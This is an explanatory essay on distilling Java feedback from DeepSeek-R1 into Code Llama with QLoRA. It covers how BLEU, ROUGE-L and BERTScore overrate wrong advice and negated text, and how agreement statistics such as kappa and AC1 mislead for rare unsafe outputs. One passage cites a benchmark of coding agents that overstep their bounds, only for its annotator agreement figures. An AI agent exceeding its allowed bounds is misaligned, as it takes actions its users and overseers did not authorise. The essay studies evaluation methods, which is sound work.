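# Feedback distilled into an open code model, automatic text scores, and the evaluation of AI safety

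## What would it mean for learned feedback to transfer to safety evaluation?

Knowledge distillation is a machine learning method that trains a weaker model, called the student, to reproduce the behaviour of a stronger one, called the teacher. People use it to build small language models that comment on work, such as a beginner's faulty program, roughly as a much larger model would. To check with little effort how well the student has learned, they often use BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore, automatic scores that measure how closely a text resembles a reference text taken as correct.

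Checking whether an AI system's output is safe is similar to commenting on code, since both involve reading something and finding what is wrong with it. A student model that has learned to comment on code might therefore also be able to judge safety. Another question is whether the automatic scores, which sometimes disagree with human judgement on code comments, also do so on safety.

### Distillation from written outputs

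A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next word. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) describes a form of distillation in which a student model trains on a teacher model's probabilities. These carry more information than the teacher's final choice because they also show which alternatives came close. *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (Kim and Rush, 2016) added a version for machine translation that needs only finished text. A trained teacher writes an output for each input, and the student trains on these pairs as if the teacher's outputs were correct. For an input x and the teacher's text ŷ, training minimizes −log p(ŷ | x), where p is the probability that the student gives to that text. This expression does not depend on whether ŷ is true. Kim and Rush's best student ran ten times faster than its teacher with little loss in translation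 quality.

The distillation at issue here uses only the teacher's text. Companies that sell access to a proprietary model usually return its text but not its token probabilities. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) calls distillation under this limit "black-box", and calls it "white-box" when the student also has access to the probabilities. Newer black-box methods exist, but *SODA* (2026) still describes plain training on teacher-written text as the dominant approach.

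Kumar and Maarek (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Models for Automated Code Review Feedback*, adapted the open model Code Llama to write feedback for people learning Java. They wanted to avoid the cost of proprietary models and the ethical problem of sending learners' code to an outside company, and an open model can run on a school's own computers. They trained Code Llama on outputs from DeepSeek-R1, whose licence allows this, and used the proprietary ChatGPT only for comparison. An organisation that screens large numbers of confidential AI outputs for safety would have much the same reasons to want a small local model.

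*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes local imitation, which copies a model on one task, from broad imitation, which tries to copy it on everything it does. Learning to give feedback on Java programs is local imitation. Transfer would mean that a student model trained on this task could also evaluate safety, which its training data never covered.

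### Training a few weights instead of all of them

Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on new and usually narrower data. Full fine-tuning adjusts all the weights, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour, which takes a lot of memory for a large model. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) trains a small set of weights and keeps the original ones frozen.

The most common kind of PEFT in this field is low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced. Much of a language model consists of large matrices, or tables of numbers. Take one such matrix W, with d rows and k columns. LoRA leaves W alone and adds a correction to it, so that the model computes with

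W + BA,

where B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. Training changes only B and A. The number r, which the user picks, is the rank of the correction: it limits how many independent patterns the correction can contain. With r = 1, every column of BA is a multiple of one single column. With r = 10, every column is a mixture of the same ten. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, the size that occurs in the Code Llama study, W holds about 16.8 million numbers, while B and A at rank 10 hold 81,920 between them, or half of one per cent.

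B starts as all zeros, so the model's behaviour is unchanged when training begins. After training, one can add BA to W permanently, and the adapted model then runs as fast as the original. Hu and colleagues hypothesised that adapting a model to a task needs only a low-rank change, even though the model's own matrices have high rank, and in their experiments with GPT-3 a rank of one or two could suffice. The file stored for each new task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

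*QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) reduces the memory that the frozen weights take up. The method stores each frozen weight in 4 bits instead of 16, converts it back to 16 bits whenever a calculation needs it, and trains the LoRA matrices in 16 bits. For a model with 65 billion weights, this cut the memory needed from more than 780 gigabytes to less than 48, which fits on one professional graphics card. The saving has to come from the frozen weights because the LoRA weights are already tiny. In one 7-billion-weight model, the LoRA weights took 26 megabytes, while the frozen weights took about 5 gigabytes even at 4 bits.

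LoRA's correction BA applies to every input, whatever its subject. A student fine-tuned on Java feedback uses the same altered weights when it checks a chatbot's medical advice, so the training can affect its safety judgements, though the mathematics does not determine whether it improves or worsens them.

### Feedback, verdicts and what counts as safety

Feedback is text that describes what is wrong with a piece of work and how its author can proceed. Kumar and Maarek's training examples contain both parts, called "knowledge about mistakes" and "knowledge about how to proceed". A verdict is a label or score, such as "safe" or "unsafe". A judge is a language model that evaluates another model's output, and most automated safety evaluation uses judges to produce verdicts.

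*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) includes an example that shows the difference between a verdict and feedback. A user asks for a function that opens files only inside the directory "/safedir". The model's code checks whether the file's path starts with "/safedir", so it would also accept files in a directory called "/safedir2". The verdict on this code is one word, "insecure". The feedback, which OpenAI's critic model wrote, points to the faulty check, explains how an attacker could get round it, and recommends a more robust one.

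One could turn feedback into a verdict with a rule, such as counting an output as unsafe whenever the comment names a danger. This works only if the commenter can also report that nothing is wrong. Kumar and Maarek asked their teacher model only for buggy programs, so their student model never saw an example that needed no correction. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques making more claims catch more bugs but also contain more nitpicks and invented faults. An unnecessary comment is a nuisance to someone learning Java, but under this rule, one that names a danger would cause a safe output to be counted as unsafe.

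Here, safety-relevant evaluation means deciding whether an output is harmful, false in a way that matters, or (for code) insecure.

- **Harmful content.** Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, present a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons that covers 12 categories of hazard, among them violent crimes, self-harm and privacy. Its evaluator, a group of fine-tuned language models checked against human ratings of a small share of responses, labels each response "violating" or "nonviolating". A chatbot that answers "How do I make a bomb?" with working instructions gives a harmful output.
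- **False statements.** Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, wrote 817 questions, on health and law among other subjects, that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. An answer recommending antibiotics for a cold would be a falsehood of this sort, fluent and familiar and capable of doing damage.
- **Insecure code.** MITRE's *CWE-89*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, covers SQL injection. A program builds a database query by pasting in whatever the user typed, and an attacker types a fragment of query language that makes the database hand over every record. The program can work perfectly for honest users.

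Insecure code is the safety problem closest to what the Code Llama student model was trained on, but the match is still loose because a beginner's bug usually stops a program from working and a security flaw often does not.

### Two meanings of transfer

*Transfer of skill* means that what the student learned from commenting on buggy code carries over to judging safety. The student should be compared with the same model before fine-tuning, since any language model already has some ability to recognise a dangerous answer. A student that judged safety fairly well, but no better than before fine-tuning, would show no transfer.

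*Transfer of the metric gap* would mean that the same automatic scores mislead in a similar way when the text is about safety. The metric gap is the difference between an output's automatic score and qualified people's judgment of it. Kumar and Maarek provide some evidence of this gap. Code Llama before fine-tuning had a BERTScore of 0.84, but manual checking found only 20 to 26% of its responses accurate. The two figures are on different scales and should not be subtracted, but someone who saw only the 0.84 would not know how often the feedback was wrong.

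A student model might become a good judge of safety without its BERTScore improving, or it might learn nothing useful and have scores that correctly reflect this. A gap between score and ability becomes a concern when the evaluator writes out its reasons, or when someone scores an AI system's answer by its similarity to a reference answer. If an evaluator returns only "safe" or "unsafe", one can count how often the label is right instead of measuring similarity.

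### Measuring whether evaluators agree

Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. It is a natural way to compare BERTScore with human ratings, which use a different scale, but it does not measure agreement. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025) point out in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* that one rater can score consistently lower than another and still rank everything in the same order.

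For verdicts, precision is the share of flagged outputs that are unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe outputs that the evaluator flags. The false negative rate is the share of unsafe outputs that it calls safe, which equals one minus recall. The false positive rate is the share of safe outputs that it calls unsafe. McAleese and colleagues define precision and recall more loosely for written feedback, as how likely each claim is to be true and how likely the critique is to catch a given bug.

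Two evaluators who label at random will agree some of the time, and chance-corrected statistics try to allow for this. Cohen's kappa is

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ),

where Pₒ is the observed share of agreement and Pₑ the share expected by chance, given how often each evaluator uses each label. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Gwet's AC1 has the same form but estimates chance differently. For two evaluators and two labels, Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues (2013), in *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, give its Pₑ as 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of cases that the two put in the first category.

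The choice between kappa and AC1 matters when one label is rare, as "unsafe" often is, because kappa can then be low even when raw agreement is high. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017) had three people classify 57 clinical trials. On one question, nearly all the trials belonged in the same category. Observed agreement on that question was 84%, kappa was 0.04 and AC1 was 0.88. Zec and colleagues conclude that researchers would always do well to use AC1.

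That advice does not suit safety evaluation. Suppose human reviewers find 5 unsafe outputs among 100. One judge calls all 100 safe, and another flags 8, including 4 of the 5 unsafe ones.

| | Judge that calls everything safe | Judge that flags 8, 4 of them rightly |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement with the reviewers | 95% | 95% |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.00 | 0.59 |
| False negative rate | 100% | 20% |
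| False positive rate | 0% | 4% |

The useless judge scores slightly higher on AC1. Kappa distinguishes the two judges, but it can be unreliable when there are few positive cases. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their bounds, reports kappas of −0.01 and −0.02 between a judge and human annotators on two rare kinds of violation, compared with 0.85 on another measure, and attributes the negative values largely to rarity. That explanation is fair but incomplete, because a kappa just below zero in such data usually means that the judge and the humans flagged almost none of the same cases, and a safety evaluation is meant to find those cases. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement beside the chance-corrected figures for this reason. When human labels are good enough to treat as the truth,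 the false negative rate is more informative than any of these agreement measures.

### Evidence about a chain that nobody has tested whole

In a complete test, researchers would distil code feedback from a large model into a small open one, then have both the small model and qualified people assess the same outputs for safety. They would compare the small model's judgements and the automatic scores with the people's assessments. No known study does all of this. Existing research covers separate parts, such as how the scores behave on code comments, what student models learn from their teachers, and how well small judge models detect harmful content.

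Such evidence bears more directly on the metric gap than on skill. BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore apply the same calculation whatever a text is about, so a weakness in that calculation should affect safety evaluation too. Skill depends on the student, teacher and training data, so a result for one combination is a weaker guide to another. Failure would also be more informative than success. If training on code feedback did not even help a model find security flaws, there would be little reason to hope it would improve detection of hate speech, but if it did help, its effect on hate speech detection would still be unknown.

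McAleese and colleagues report the nearest result on skill. They trained CriticGPT, a critic from the GPT-4 family, to find bugs in code, then ran it on ChatGPT training answers that a first human reviewer had rated "flawless". Most of these answers were not about code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer again using the critique, and in 24% of these cases judged that it had found a fault that substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second reviewers who worked without critiques lowered the ratings of "flawless" answers by as much only 6% of the time.

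So a critic trained on code can find real faults elsewhere. The comparison somewhat overstates its skill, because the 24% covers only answers it had already picked out, and we can't tell from the experiment how many faults it missed. CriticGPT also learned from human ratings of critiques rather than a teacher's text, it was far larger than a 7-billion-parameter Code Llama, and the faults concerned general quality. I think this is a reason to take transfer of skill seriously in large models, but only weak support for it in a small distilled one.

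## What do BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore measure?

BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore score a model's text, called the candidate, only by comparing it with the reference. If the candidate is a comment on a program, the program is not an input, so the score depends on how much the comment resembles a true one, and only indirectly on whether it is true.

That is often a reasonable substitute, since good translations of a sentence tend to share words. It suits advice less well, because one word can decide whether the advice works, and a bug may have several fixes with little wording in common.

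### A bug with two fixes

One Java program in Kumar and Maarek's training data defines a general class, Vehicle, and a more specific one, Car, which adds a method called startEngine. The program puts a Car into a list declared as holding Vehicles, then loops over the list, naming each item v and calling startEngine on it. Java will not compile this because the compiler checks the declared type of v, Vehicle, which has no such method.

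DeepSeek-R1's advice on this program, shortened to ten words, can serve as the reference: "cast v to Car inside the loop before calling startEngine". A cast makes the compiler treat v as a Car, so the call compiles. Now compare two invented alternatives:

- "cast v to Vehicle inside the loop before calling startEngine"
- "declare the list as holding Car objects so that the method is found"

Casting v to Vehicle is useless because v already has that type, so the same error comes back. Changing the list to hold Cars works, but the learner also has to declare v as a Car in the loop, which the advice leaves out. The loop can then call startEngine without a cast. This is arguably a better fix than casting v to Car, which would crash the running program if someone later added a different kind of vehicle to the list. The compiler would reject that addition to a list of Cars.

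### BLEU

Papineni and colleagues introduced BLEU in 2002 for machine translation. It counts n-grams, or runs of n consecutive words, for n from one to four. For each n, the precision pₙ is the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the reference. The count is "clipped", so each occurrence of an n-gram in the reference can match only once. The advice about the list contains "the" twice and the reference contains it once, so only one counts. Without clipping, a candidate consisting only of "the" repeated ten times would have a perfect p₁.

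The score is

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4),

the geometric mean of the four precisions multiplied by a brevity penalty, BP. The penalty is 1 when the candidate is at least as long as the reference. Otherwise it is e^(1 − r/c), where r is the length of the reference and c that of the candidate. Without it, a model could get a high score by writing two or three safe words and stopping.

The useless advice differs from the reference in one word out of ten. As a result, one single word, two word pairs, three three-word sequences and four four-word sequences don't match the reference.

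| | "cast v to Vehicle …" (useless) | "declare the list …" (works) |
|---|---|---|
| Single words matched | 9/10 | 2/13 |
| Pairs | 7/9 | 0/12 |
| Triples | 5/8 | 0/11 |
| Runs of four | 3/7 | 0/10 |
| BLEU | 0.66 | 0 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.90 | 0.17 |

The advice that works scores zero because a geometric mean is zero whenever any of its terms is zero. This is partly a misuse of BLEU, which Papineni and colleagues designed to score a whole test set. Used that way, BLEU adds up the matches from all sentences before dividing, and some sentence nearly always has a matching run of four words. People who score single sentences usually apply smoothing, which replaces the zeros with small positive numbers. A common version adds 1 to the numerator and denominator of every fraction except the one for single words, which raises the advice that works to 0.10 and the useless advice to 0.70.

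Such choices can matter more than the difference between two models. *On the Evaluation of Neural Code Summarization* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2021) scored the same model outputs with six variants of BLEU that other researchers had used. One model's summaries scored from 12.14 to 40.18 on a scale of 0 to 100, depending on the variant. The highest score came from a version of a popular software library with a bug that left zero precisions out of the average. In another version, a precision could exceed 700% for very short sentences. A BLEU score is hard to interpret unless readers know which variant and software produced it.

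### ROUGE-L

Chin-Yew Lin introduced ROUGE, a family of scores for summaries, in 2004. Kumar and Maarek used ROUGE-L, which looks for the longest common subsequence, the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order. Other words may come in between. If this series has L words, then

precision P = L / (words in the candidate),
recall R = L / (words in the reference),
F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

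The useless advice shares nine words with the reference in the right order, so its precision, recall and F1 are all 0.90. The good advice shares two, "Car" and a later "the", which gives a precision of 2/13, a recall of 2/10 and an F1 of 0.17. Because ROUGE-L allows gaps, an isolated wrong word lowers the score less than it does in BLEU, even when the advice depends on that word, as it does here.

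The same thing happens with real review comments. *Retrieval-Augmented Code Review Comment Generation* (Hong and Baik, 2025) gives an example in which a human reviewer wrote that a method should return ReadOnlyArray, not ReadOnlyArrayInterface, and added that the latter is internal. One automatic system found the most similar old code and reused its comment, which matched the reviewer's wording except that it named ReadOnlyDictionary and ReadOnlyDictionaryInterface, which have nothing to do with the code under review. Another system wrote "It should return ReadOnlyArray here", which is correct but short. With punctuation ignored, the comment about the wrong class gets a BLEU of 0.32 and a ROUGE-L of 0.77, while the correct one gets 0.14 and 0.44. The correct comment's BLEU is low mainly because of the brevity penalty, which multiplies it by 0.20.

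One remedy is to collect several references. If one of them included the fix that changes the list, the good advice would score well. But more references can only add matches, so the useless cast would still score 0.66.

*Towards Neural Language Evaluators* (2019) argues that adding a few negations can reverse a summary's meaning while its BLEU and ROUGE scores stay high, and that a faithful paraphrase can score low. It also compares the scores with human ratings of how similar pairs of sentences are in meaning. The correlation with those ratings was 0.31 for BLEU and 0.47 for ROUGE, compared with 0.92 for a metric built on the language model RoBERTa.

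### BERTScore

Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) designed BERTScore to give credit for paraphrases. In their example, the reference is "people like foreign cars", and BLEU ranks "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars" because the first sentence shares the phrase "people like" with the reference.

BERTScore uses an encoder, a language model that turns each word or piece of a word into a vector (a long list of numbers). The vector depends on the sentence around the word, so "bank" has one vector in a sentence about rivers and another in a sentence about loans. The similarity of two words is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

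Call the reference's vectors x₁ to xₖ and the candidate's y₁ to yₘ. Each word in one text then takes its closest counterpart in the other:

recall R = (1/k) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ),
precision P = (1/m) Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ),
F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

This matching is "greedy" and has no equivalent of BLEU's clipping, so a word takes its best match even if another word has already used it.

The useless cast example shows why the method is still weak on small errors. Nine of its ten words appear in the same positions in the reference, so their vectors will be nearly the same. "Vehicle" will probably match "Car", a closely related word. If the nine words match at 0.98 and the tenth at 0.85 (invented figures), precision, recall and F1 are all (9 × 0.98 + 0.85)/10 = 0.967. Even if "Vehicle" matched nothing, the score would be 0.88. A single wrong word can lower the average less in a longer comment, although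 it may make the whole comment wrong.

An optional setting gives more weight to rare words. A word's weight is −log of the share of reference sentences that contain it, a quantity called inverse document frequency. In the example, this would make "Car" count for more than "the". It does not help with negation, because "not" is common and would lose weight. Zhang and colleagues found that the weighting sometimes helped a little in translation, and they left it out of most of their experiments. It was more useful for image captions, where they suggest that people care more about content words.

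### Why raw BERTScores sit close to 1

BERTScore can theoretically range from −1 to 1, but *Rescaling BERTScore with Baselines*, a note by the metric's developers, reports that scores from the large RoBERTa model often fall between 0.85 and 0.95. Zhang and colleagues suspect that scores are this high because of the geometry of the vectors, which tend to point in similar directions whatever the words. Greedy matching also raises the score, since every word gets credit for its nearest counterpart, however poor the match.

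The developers therefore offer a rescaled version. They pair up sentences at random from a large collection of web text, average the BERTScore of these unrelated pairs, and call the result b. A raw score x then becomes

(x − b) / (1 − b),

so that unrelated sentences score about 0 and identical ones 1. The documentation of their software, *bert score*, includes an example with the default English encoder in which an F1 of 0.9593 becomes 0.7590. Solving for b gives 0.831. The developers' note has the average on a translation test falling from 0.9311 to 0.5758, which implies a slightly higher b of 0.838.

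Two unrelated English sentences thus score about 0.83. A raw 0.84 from this encoder, the same number as Code Llama's score, would be 0.05 after rescaling. The invented 0.967 for the useless cast would become 0.80.

Rescaling stretches every difference between scores about sixfold, including differences caused by harmless changes of wording. It does not change the ranking of candidates or the correlation with human ratings, so a metric that barely responds to the word "not" is no better at detecting it after rescaling.

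### Negation, swapped names and other small edits

In *REBEAL*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) ran a controlled test of how different kinds of error affect metric scores. They took 705 English passages with human-edited translations into German, Chinese and Korean, damaged each translation in one of seven ways, and used it as the reference for an unchanged machine translation. A good metric should score the machine translation higher against the clean reference than against the damaged one. Damaging the reference instead of the candidate makes no difference to an unweighted BERTScore F1, which is the same when the two texts are swapped.

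| Damage to the reference | Average fall in BERTScore | Cases where the damaged reference scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| Typos across 30 to 90% of the text | 0.094 | 0% |
| Replaced by a neighbouring passage | 0.066 | 4% |
| Neighbouring passage added at the end | 0.023 | 0% |
| Meaning reversed by adding or removing a negation | 0.011 | 5% |
| Names swapped for other names | −0.037 | 95% |

Typos lowered the score more than eight times as much as reversing the meaning did. The comparison is a little unfair because the typos affected a large part of the text and the negation only a word or two, but an average over words can be expected to behave this way. The second row offers a better comparison. Replacing the whole reference with a different passage lowered the score by 0.066, about six times as much as changing "improved symptoms" to "did not improve symptoms".

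BERTScore fell in about 95% of the negation cases, so the score usually moves the right way when everything else is held fixed. In real use, two candidates also differ in many other ways, which can easily mask a difference of 0.011. In a sample covering all seven kinds of damage, human annotators preferred the clean version 99.8% of the time and called the rest ties.

The figures for names look even worse, but they are a doubtful measure of sensitivity to names. Changing a name in the reference should make it less like the translation, yet the scores went up. The score on chrF, which counts shared runs of characters on a scale of 0 to 100, rose by 43 points, which is too much for a few names to explain. GPT-5.5 wrote the swapped references, which probably also resembled the machine translations in other ways.

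Zhang and colleagues ran a cleaner test of what happens when names change places, using 667 sentence pairs from a collection called PAWS. In these pairs, swapping words often changes the meaning, as when "Flights from New York to Florida" becomes "Flights from Florida to New York". They measured how often each metric scored a true paraphrase above a false one, which random guessing would do 50% of the time. BLEU did so 52.7% of the time, ROUGE-L 53.6% and BERTScore 68.5%. On ordinary pairs of questions, the figures were 70.7%, 74.0% and 76.1%. BERTScore is clearly better than the word-counting scores on PAWS, but it still gets almost a third of the comparisons wrong.

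Earlier studies of negation had similar results. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (Anschütz, Lozano and Groh, 2023) reviews several in which BERTScore and similar metrics gave high scores to negated sentences. In one study, scores fell steadily as researchers damaged sentences more heavily in other ways, but stayed fairly high for negation. The underlying language models seem to be the cause. BERT, the model after which BERTScore is named, tends to fill a gap in a sentence with the same word whether or not the sentence contains "not".

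Training can partly correct a metric's insensitivity to negation. Anschütz and colleagues built a set of about 69,000 sentence pairs, half negated and half paraphrased, and used it to train a version of BLEURT, a metric that learns from human ratings. On a benchmark of translation errors, this version's sensitivity to negation was 0.93, compared with 0.15 for the standard BLEURT-20. It still hardly reacted to words in the wrong order, a weakness of the small model they had started from. Training a metric to detect one kind of error can therefore leave it insensitive to other changes in meaning.

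The size of the effect also depends on the language and the task. *Revisiting Metric Reliability for Fine-grained Evaluation of Machine Translation and Summarization* (2025) tested Indian languages and found that negation lowered BERTScore noticeably in Tamil and Telugu but much less in the others. Shuffling the words caused the largest falls in translation, while changing individual characters caused the largest falls in summaries. Small gaps also occur outside constructed tests. *BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore* (2021) discusses a translation by Twitter's system that badly distorted an angry message about people starving. METEOR, a relative of BLEU that also matches synonyms, scored it 0.91, compared with 0.99 for a correct translation.

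### What the scores are good for

The scores are still useful because they are fast and repeatable. On a single consumer graphics card, Zhang and colleagues computed BERTScore for a test set of 2,998 sentences in 15.6 seconds, and BLEU took 5.4 seconds. The same texts and settings give the same score each time, which is not true of human raters. BERTScore's software also prints the encoder, layer and version with each result so that others can reproduce it.

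These scores are also much better at comparing whole systems than at judging single sentences. Across the 16 German-to-English systems in the 2018 round of WMT, a yearly competition for translation systems, average BLEU had a correlation of 0.971 with human ratings, and average BERTScore 0.999. For single sentences, Zhang and colleagues used Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that a metric puts in the same order as people do minus the share it puts in the opposite order. BLEU's tau was 0.415 and BERTScore's 0.550, so they ordered roughly 71% and 78% of the pairs correctly. System averages can also match human ratings poorly, as with five systems translating from Turkish, where BERTScore's correlation was only 0.499.

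Averaging scores over thousands of sentences helps because many errors in the scores are accidents of wording that mostly cancel out. A system may lose points on one sentence for an unusual but correct phrase and gain points on another for a lucky match. Averaging does not remove the effect of errors that a system makes regularly. A model that wrote advice in exactly the right style but often named the wrong class would still have a high average.

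All of this assumes that the reference is good. Kim and colleagues looked at translation competitions in which experts had marked errors in the human references as well as in the machine translations. The reference ranked first for five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but for none of three in 2024. Depending on the language pair, 19% to 87% of reference passages contained at least one error. When a candidate improves on its reference, the improvement counts as a difference and can lower the score. Likewise, when a student model is scored against its teacher's text, BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore can show that the student has come to write more like the teacher, but not that it has corrected one of the teacher's mistakes.

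## How well did Code Llama learn to give feedback from a larger model?

Fine-tuning on text from DeepSeek-R1 raised the share of comments in which Code Llama identified the main mistake in a Java program from 20% to 61%. Kumar and Maarek, who carried out the study with Michael Lones and Hind Zantout, got these figures by having an instructor read the comments. They also scored the comments with BLEU, ROUGE-L and BERTScore, so the experiment also bears on how well those scores reflect the quality of feedback. However, 47% of the tuned model's comments still contained misleading advice, and putting three examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning produced most of the same gain in finding mistakes.

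### 425 programs with known bugs

Few collections of beginners' programs are public, so Kumar and Maarek had DeepSeek-R1 write both the programs and the feedback. They went through 13 research papers on novices' errors and listed 85 types of bug, from syntax errors to misunderstandings of how objects work. For each type, they asked DeepSeek-R1 for five short Java programs containing the bug, making 425 examples in total. Each program came with an explanation of the mistake and a hint that did not give away the corrected code. Kumar, who teaches introductory programming, checked the feedback.

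DeepSeek-R1 had an easier task than Code Llama. It was given a bug and wrote a program containing it, whereas Code Llama receives only the program and has to find the bug. This probably made the training text more accurate. But the experiment never measured how well DeepSeek-R1 finds bugs in unfamiliar code, so there is no teacher's score to compare with Code Llama's 61%.

To test the student model on bugs it had not trained on, the researchers used five-fold cross-validation. They divided the bug types into five groups, trained on four, tested on the fifth, and repeated this until every group had served as the test. If the groups were equal, each of the five models trained on 340 examples of 68 bug types and was tested on 85 programs with 17 new types. A random split of the 425 examples would have made the test much easier, because most test programs would have closely resembled programs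 in the training data.

The 61% therefore reflects some ability to handle new kinds of bug. The test programs are still similar to the training programs, since the same teacher model wrote them all in one language and one format, and every program contains a bug. The model was also prompted for "Knowledge about Mistakes", so it never had to determine whether a program was faulty.

### How much of the model changed

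Kumar and Maarek chose the 7-billion-weight version of Code Llama that its developers had trained to follow instructions, because it is fast and needs little computing power. They used QLoRA with a rank of 10 to add corrections to the query and value matrices in each layer. These matrices are part of attention, which lets the model use other words in the text while it processes a given word. The query matrix helps determine which of those words count, and the value matrix determines what information they contribute.

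The model's configuration file on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, lists 32 layers and a width of 4,096. Each correction BA has 2 × 4,096 × 10 weights, so the total number of trained weights is

32 layers × 2 matrices × 2 × 4,096 × 10 = 5,242,880.

Kumar and Maarek report the same figure. They trained about 0.08% of the whole model, which has 6,743,789,568 weights, including the new ones.

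Query and value matrices are a common choice. With a fixed number of trainable weights for GPT-3, Hu and colleagues got better results by dividing them between these two matrices than by putting them all into the query matrix. They also warned that a small rank would not suffice for every task, such as one in a different language from the one the model had learned. Giving feedback on Java doesn't require Code Llama to learn a new language, since it had already trained on a huge amount of code. With 340 examples and so few trainable weights, fine-tuning probably taught the model more about how to apply the Java it had already learned than about Java itself.

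### Fine-tuning compared with three examples in a prompt

The researchers tested Code Llama in three conditions. In the baseline condition, the untuned model received a one-sentence request for feedback. For in-context learning, they added three programs with DeepSeek-R1's feedback to the request, without changing the model's weights. The fine-tuned model received the same request as the baseline. Kumar then rated the comments on four yes-or-no criteria, three of which appear here.

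| | Baseline | Three examples in the prompt | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies the core mistake | 20% | 54% | 61% |
| Gives a helpful hint | 26% | 46% | 60% |
| Contains a wrong fix or irrelevant advice | 83% | 60% | 47% |

The fourth criterion was whether the comment had the requested two-part format. The baseline model used it 54% of the time and the fine-tuned model 95%.

Adding three examples to the prompt raised the untuned Code Llama's score for identifying mistakes by 34 percentage points, compared with 41 from fine-tuning, and its score for helpful hints by 20 points, compared with 34. Since a prompt cannot change a model's weights, the untuned model must already have been able to find many of these bugs, and its original 20% partly reflects a misreading of the task. For the evaluation of AI outputs, this means that a large improvement after fine-tuning does not show that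 a model has acquired a new ability to detect faults, unless the comparison includes an untuned model with a good prompt.

Because 61% and 47% add up to 108%, at least 8% of the fine-tuned model's comments both identified the real mistake and gave misleading advice. A beginner who follows such a comment may fix one problem and create another. Kumar and Maarek call the remaining errors a concern and recommend checking the feedback before using the model in teaching.

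Some of the improvement may come from writing less. In *Humanizing Automated Programming Feedback*, Pădurean, Liut and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the open model Llama3-8B on 1,903 comments by undergraduates learning C, without a larger model as teacher. With a basic prompt, the untuned model wrote 256 words on average and was correct 57% of the time. With a prompt requiring a short hint, it averaged 28 words and was correct 72% of the time. The fine-tuned model averaged 48 words and was correct 87% of the time. The researchers suggest that shorter comments leave fewer chances for error.

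In a sample of the undergraduates' comments, only 77% were correct, so the tuned model did better than the comments it had learned from. That is encouraging for training on imperfect feedback, but the task was easier than Code Llama's. The prompt included a corrected version of each program, so the model had to describe the difference between two versions rather than find an unknown fault. The 30 test programs were also the ones the undergraduates had written about.

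### Is 61% reliably better than 54%?

Kumar and Maarek write that fine-tuning "significantly outperforms prompt engineering", but they report no significance test and do not say how many comments Kumar rated. The most likely numbers are all 425 or a single set of 85.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out how to calculate the uncertainty of such a comparison. If the share of comments that pass is p₁ in one condition and p₂ in another, with n comments rated in each, the standard error of the difference is

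SE = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n].

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed difference. For the difference between 61% and 54%, the standard error is 7.6 percentage points with 85 comments and 3.4 with 425.

| Advantage of fine-tuning over three examples | Observed | Interval if n = 85 | Interval if n = 425 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies the core mistake | 7 points | −8 to 22 | 0.4 to 14 |
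| Gives a helpful hint | 14 points | −1 to 29 | 7 to 21 |
| Avoids misleading advice | 13 points | −2 to 28 | 6 to 20 |

With 85 comments, all three advantages could be due to chance. With 425, the advantage in identifying mistakes would barely be statistically significant, and this calculation wrongly treats the 425 programs as independent. They come in groups of five with the same type of bug, and a model that misunderstands one program in a group is likely to misunderstand others.

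For groups of five, Miller's correction amounts to multiplying the standard error by √(1 + 4c), where c is the average correlation between results within a group. If c were 1, the 425 programs would carry no more information than 85. Even a correlation of 0.03 would make the 7-point advantage non-significant.

Comparing the results program by program, however, would narrow the interval, because both conditions used the same programs and some programs are hard for any model. If results in the two conditions had a correlation of 0.3, and the differences between them had a correlation of 0.2 within each bug type, the standard error would be 3.8 points and the interval would run from −0.4 to 14.4. These correlations are guesses, but they show how close the result is to statistical significance. Publishing the individual ratings would settle whether the interval includes zero.

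The comparison with the baseline is not open to the same doubt, because even with 85 comments, the 41-point improvement in identifying mistakes is six times its standard error.

The study's results by type of bug cast more doubt on the 61%. Kumar and Maarek report that the fine-tuned model was 49% accurate on imperative errors, which concern step-by-step instructions such as loops, and 52% accurate on object-oriented errors, which concern classes and objects. If every program belongs to one of these categories, overall accuracy must lie between 49% and 52%. The researchers do not explain the discrepancy, but they may have used a stricter definition of accuracy for the two categories or rated a different set of comments. If about 50% is the right figure for identifying mistakes, fine-tuning did slightly worse at this than putting three examples in a prompt.

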